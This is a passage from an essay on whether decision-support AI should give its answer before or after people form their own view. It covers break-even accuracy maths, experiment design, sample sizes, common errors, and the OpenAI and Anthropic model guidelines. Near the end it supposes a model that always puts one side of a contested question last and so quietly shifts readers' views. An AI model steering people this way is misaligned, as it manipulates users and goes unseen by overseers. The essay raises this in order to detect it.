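- If there is no correct answer, present both sides, vary which comes first, and leave out the AI's conclusion unless the person asks for it.
- If there is a correct answer but the person can't judge it, or delay is dangerous, show the AI's answer first along with its evidence. This assumes that the AI is reliable. If it isn't, it should say that it doesn't know.
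- If there is a correct answer, the person can judge it and delay is cheap, compare the AI's accuracy with the break-even figure derived below. Use AI-first above that figure and person-first below it. If nobody has measured the AI's accuracy, use person-first.

Holding the AI's answer back without recording a view is mainly a fallback for people who won't fill in a form.

| | Correct answer? | AI compared with the person | Can the person judge alone? | Cost of delay | Choice |
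|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual query | Yes | Usually better | Often not | High for the stakes | AI-first |
| Diagnosis | Yes | Better in some tests | Yes | From a minute to a life | AI-first if tested locally or urgent, otherwise person-first |
| Deposit dispute | Yes for the cause, partly for the amount | Unknown | Yes | Low | Person-first, with a neutral statement |
| Contested political question | Not for the values involved | Doesn't apply to the values | Yes | Low | Both sides, no unrequested conclusion |

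Someone who types "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" into a search engine probably has no view on the answer, and a form or a 30-second wait would mostly drive them away. The main danger is that the AI answers without a reliable basis or gives the rule for the wrong country, so the answer should include the place where the rule applies.

Choosing an order is harder for diagnosis. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial outscored unaided doctors, which supports AI-first for cases like those. But the trial used written cases, and a hospital that hasn't checked the AI on its own patients doesn't really know whether it would outscore the doctors there. The hospital could start by having doctors record their answers to non-urgent cases before they see the AI's, then compare how often each is right. If the AI does better, the hospital can switch to AI-first, but it should keep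 a small random share of non-urgent cases person-first. Otherwise it won't notice if the AI's advantage disappears after a software update or a change in the patients.

For the deposit panel, ten extra minutes is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a dispute over 1,000, the file is short enough for a lay member to judge, and nobody has measured the AI's accuracy. The panel can combine two remedies. The lay member reads a neutral statement that both parties have checked, then reads the file with the letters in random order, fills in the form, and only then sees the AI's conclusion.

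Parts of the rent-cap question are factual, such as what happened to rents and building in cities that already have a cap, and the AI can answer those directly. On the choice between cheaper rents for current tenants and more homes for future ones, the AI should give the best case for each side. Users who write down their view before asking, without showing it to the AI, can tell later whether it has changed.

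### The break-even accuracy

Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. Compared with some other procedure, AI-first lowers people's accuracy by g points when the AI is wrong and raises it by c points when the AI is right. Its average effect is

a × c − (1 − a) × g

This is zero at the break-even accuracy:

a* = g / (g + c)

AI-first produces more right answers than the alternative if the AI is right more often than the break-even accuracy, a*. Being more accurate than the person isn't enough. If g is 30 and c is 10, a* is 75%. An AI that is right 72% of the time would then lower accuracy slightly by going first, even if its users are right only 60% of the time on their own.

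The first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with the mock criminal cases, provides numbers to try. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people judged correctly before seeing its assessment and 36.8% after seeing it, so g is 29.4 points. For right assessments, the published figures are the shares of people who were correct on both of two cases: 63.2% after seeing the AI's assessment and 35.1% before. If a person's answers to the two cases are independent, the accuracy on a single case is the square root of each share. That gives 79.5% and 59.2%, so c is about 20.3 points, and

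a* = 29.4 / (29.4 + 20.3) ≈ 0.59

The AI in the experiment was right in two-thirds of cases, slightly above this 59%. Seeing its assessments should therefore have raised average accuracy by about 4 points.

The 59% is a rough estimate. It assumes that people's results on the two cases were independent, but careful people probably did well on both. At the extreme, if everyone who got one case right also got the other right, c would be 28.1 and a* would be 51%. Sampling error matters more. With about 75 people in each group, g could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 45 points, which alone would put a* anywhere from 41% to 69%.

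The calculation also compares AI-first decisions with judgments made before any advice, so it estimates how accurate an AI must be for showing its assessment to be better than showing nothing. A designer can't use it to choose between AI-first and person-first procedures, because people who record a view first also see the AI's answer before making their final decision. Once they had seen it, the gap after wrong assessments shrank to 9 points. Agudo and colleagues give no matching figure for right assessments in that experiment, so a* can't be calculated for the two orders from it.

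Buçinca and colleagues' carbohydrate experiment comes closer, since its figures are for final answers. Compared with slowing people down, showing the suggestion at once lowered accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong (g) and raised it by about 5 when the AI was right (c). The break-even accuracy is therefore 19/24, or 79%, though this estimate is also rough. On these figures, a designer who relied on the 59% and put an AI with 70% accuracy first would lose about 2 points of accuracy (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 19).

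The formula can also allow for the cost of delay and for errors that do unequal harm. Let k be how much worse it is to lose a right answer because of bad advice than to miss one that good advice would have supplied. Let d be the number of points of accuracy that the designer would give up to avoid the delay. Then

a* = (k × g − d) / (k × g + c)

With g at 19 and c at 5, counting delay as a loss of 3 points lowers the break-even accuracy from 79% to 67%. If delay counts for nothing but errors from bad advice count double, the break-even accuracy rises to 88%. A designer might well count those errors double when every panel in the country uses the same software, because a mistake in the software would recur in many cases.

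### Testing a deployed assistant

Other people's values for g and c are a poor substitute for the designer's own. To measure them for the deposit software, a researcher can start with closed files in which the answer later became clear, perhaps because the tenant admitted the damage or a dated photograph turned up. The AI writes one brief for each file, and the researcher freezes the text so that everyone reads identical words. Volunteers who resemble real panel members are then randomly assigned to four groups:

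| Group | What they do |
|---|---|
| AI-first | Read the brief, read the file, decide |
| AI-last | Read the file, read the brief, decide |
| Person-first | Read the file, record a view, read the brief, decide |
| No AI | Read the file, look through it again, decide |

The difference between AI-first and AI-last is the order effect. The difference between AI-last and person-first shows the added effect of recording a view. The no-AI group shows whether the brief helps more than a second look at the file.

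The files should include some that the AI gets right and some that it gets wrong, in roughly the proportion that users will meet. The AI's own mistakes are better test material than planted ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. The researcher should also tell participants the AI's true accuracy, let them say "I don't know", and ask for a probability and an amount as well as a verdict.

A month later, the same people judge a new file without the AI, to test whether working with it has changed how they judge alone, which could affect many future tenants. They also judge one of the old files again, to test whether the effect of hearing the AI's argument first has faded.

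Live disputes are unsuitable for most of these tests. Nobody should give a panel a brief known to be wrong when a real tenant's money is at stake. A panel could randomise the order of an honest brief if the parties knew about it, but because the correct awards aren't known, it would learn only whether the order changes awards.

A test can also combine order with another feature. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned laboratory experiment in which participants will make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation. It crosses order (AI first or person first) with whether participants receive warnings about the AI's accuracy. This design could show whether a warning helps more in one order than in the other, which would be hard to establish with two separate experiments.

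### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a difference between 60% and 50% accuracy. The usual standards are 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

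The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Four groups would need about 1,540 people in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting 55% against 50% takes about 1,560 per group. Agudo and colleagues' first experiment had about 75 people per group. By the same formula, a difference would have to be at least about 23 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with groups that size, so a real 9-point benefit from recording a view first could easily have gone undetected.

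The figure of 385 applies when each person judges one case. If each judges ten, the study needs fewer people, but ten answers from one person carry less information than single answers from ten people. The researcher can correct for this by multiplying the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.2, the requirement is 385 × 2.8, or 1,078 judgments, which takes 108 people per group.

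That number is enough for overall accuracy but not for g. If the AI is wrong on two of the ten files, g depends on only two judgments per person, and the same correction gives 385 × 1.2 / 2, or 231 people per group. Showing more wrong briefs would save money, but participants might notice how often the AI is wrong and stop trusting it, which would change what the researcher is trying to measure.

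Follow-ups need far more people than the initial test because the effect fades. In one of the persuasion experiments, about 40% of an AI's effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 10-point difference would shrink to 4 points, and detecting it would take about 2,450 people per group. Most teams can't afford that, so they should publish the follow-up as an estimate with a wide margin of error. If they don't detect a difference, they shouldn't conclude that the effect is gone.

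### Mistakes that spoil the comparison

Several of these appear in published experiments:

- **Comparing people at different stages.** Reading Agudo and colleagues' 66.2% and 36.8% as an order effect would be an example.
- **Putting the AI's mistake in a fixed place.** In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, the wrong assessment always came third, after two right ones. Those may have built up trust, so the same mistake in the first case might have misled fewer people.
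- **Letting the content change with the order.** If the AI in the person-first group reads the person's answer, the two groups receive different advice.
- **Using too few cases.** With four stories, one odd story can look like an order effect. Every case should appear in every order.
- **Using a coarse scale.** On a scale of low, medium and high, someone can become much less sure without changing their answer.
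- **Scoring agreement instead of accuracy.** Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, software used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. As with the US risk scores, agreement alone doesn't show influence.
- **Ignoring people who drop out.** If the form drives away the least patient participants, the person-first group will look more careful than it is. The researcher should report how many people left each group and check whether plausible answers from them would change the result.
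- **Choosing the comparison afterwards.** Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26%, so the researcher should name the main comparison in advance.
- **Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference".** With 385 people per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 7 points either way. A measured gap of zero would still be compatible with a real one of 5.

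### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these address some of the same issues as the four questions. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Before this revision, OpenAI had already said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

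The revision also adds guidance on what OpenAI calls human agency, people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), when a user who has said they want to learn a skill asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the user choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. This resembles an optional person-first procedure, although it applies only to users who have said they want to learn.

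One of OpenAI's examples in the same report is close to the second remedy. A user who once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order immediately and flatly refusing as violations. The approved response is to ask whether the user intends this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. The pause is legitimate because the user asked for help with impulses, whereas a compulsory wait before every answer would ignore what most users want.

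*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about users who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The deposit dispute is a hard case because a lay member who asks "What should we award?" wants a number but might judge better after another ten minutes without one.

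Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude is more explicit about volunteering opinions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral wording and generally not offer its own opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, which is close to the approach suggested by the first of the four questions. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's on rules of action.

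The decision procedure differs from both because it depends on how accurate the AI is on a particular kind of question and how people's accuracy changes when it goes first. A model can't observe either in a single conversation, so the developer or the company deploying it has to measure them.

None of the rules described here settles the order of presentation. They don't say:

- whether the model should invite the user's view before giving its own on a consequential judgment
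- whether a conclusion or a proposed number should come before the evidence or after it
- which side of a contested question should come first, or whether that should vary
- where a product should put the AI's answer on a page with other sources

The last of these is a decision about the product, which a document about model behaviour may never cover. For the others, a company using OpenAI's models can probably set its own rule, since developers can change most defaults. The deposit software could instruct the model to withhold its figure until the lay member has locked the form. Without such an instruction, the order depends on the model's judgment. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*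 that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, and that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Leaving the order to the model's judgment is risky because the model may always put the same side last, and no one could tell from a single conversation. Suppose hearing a side last wins over 2% of readers, and a model always puts the case against rent caps last. Among a million readers, 20,000 would end up against caps because of the order alone, even though each answer gave both sides equal space. A random order would cancel this out only on average, as with the panel's letters.

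A developer can check for such a habit with little effort by asking the model for the arguments about rent caps in 200 fresh conversations and counting how often each side comes first. Half the questions should mention supporters first and half should mention opponents first. If the order of the arguments is random, each side should come first in between about 86 and 114 answers in 95% of such tests.
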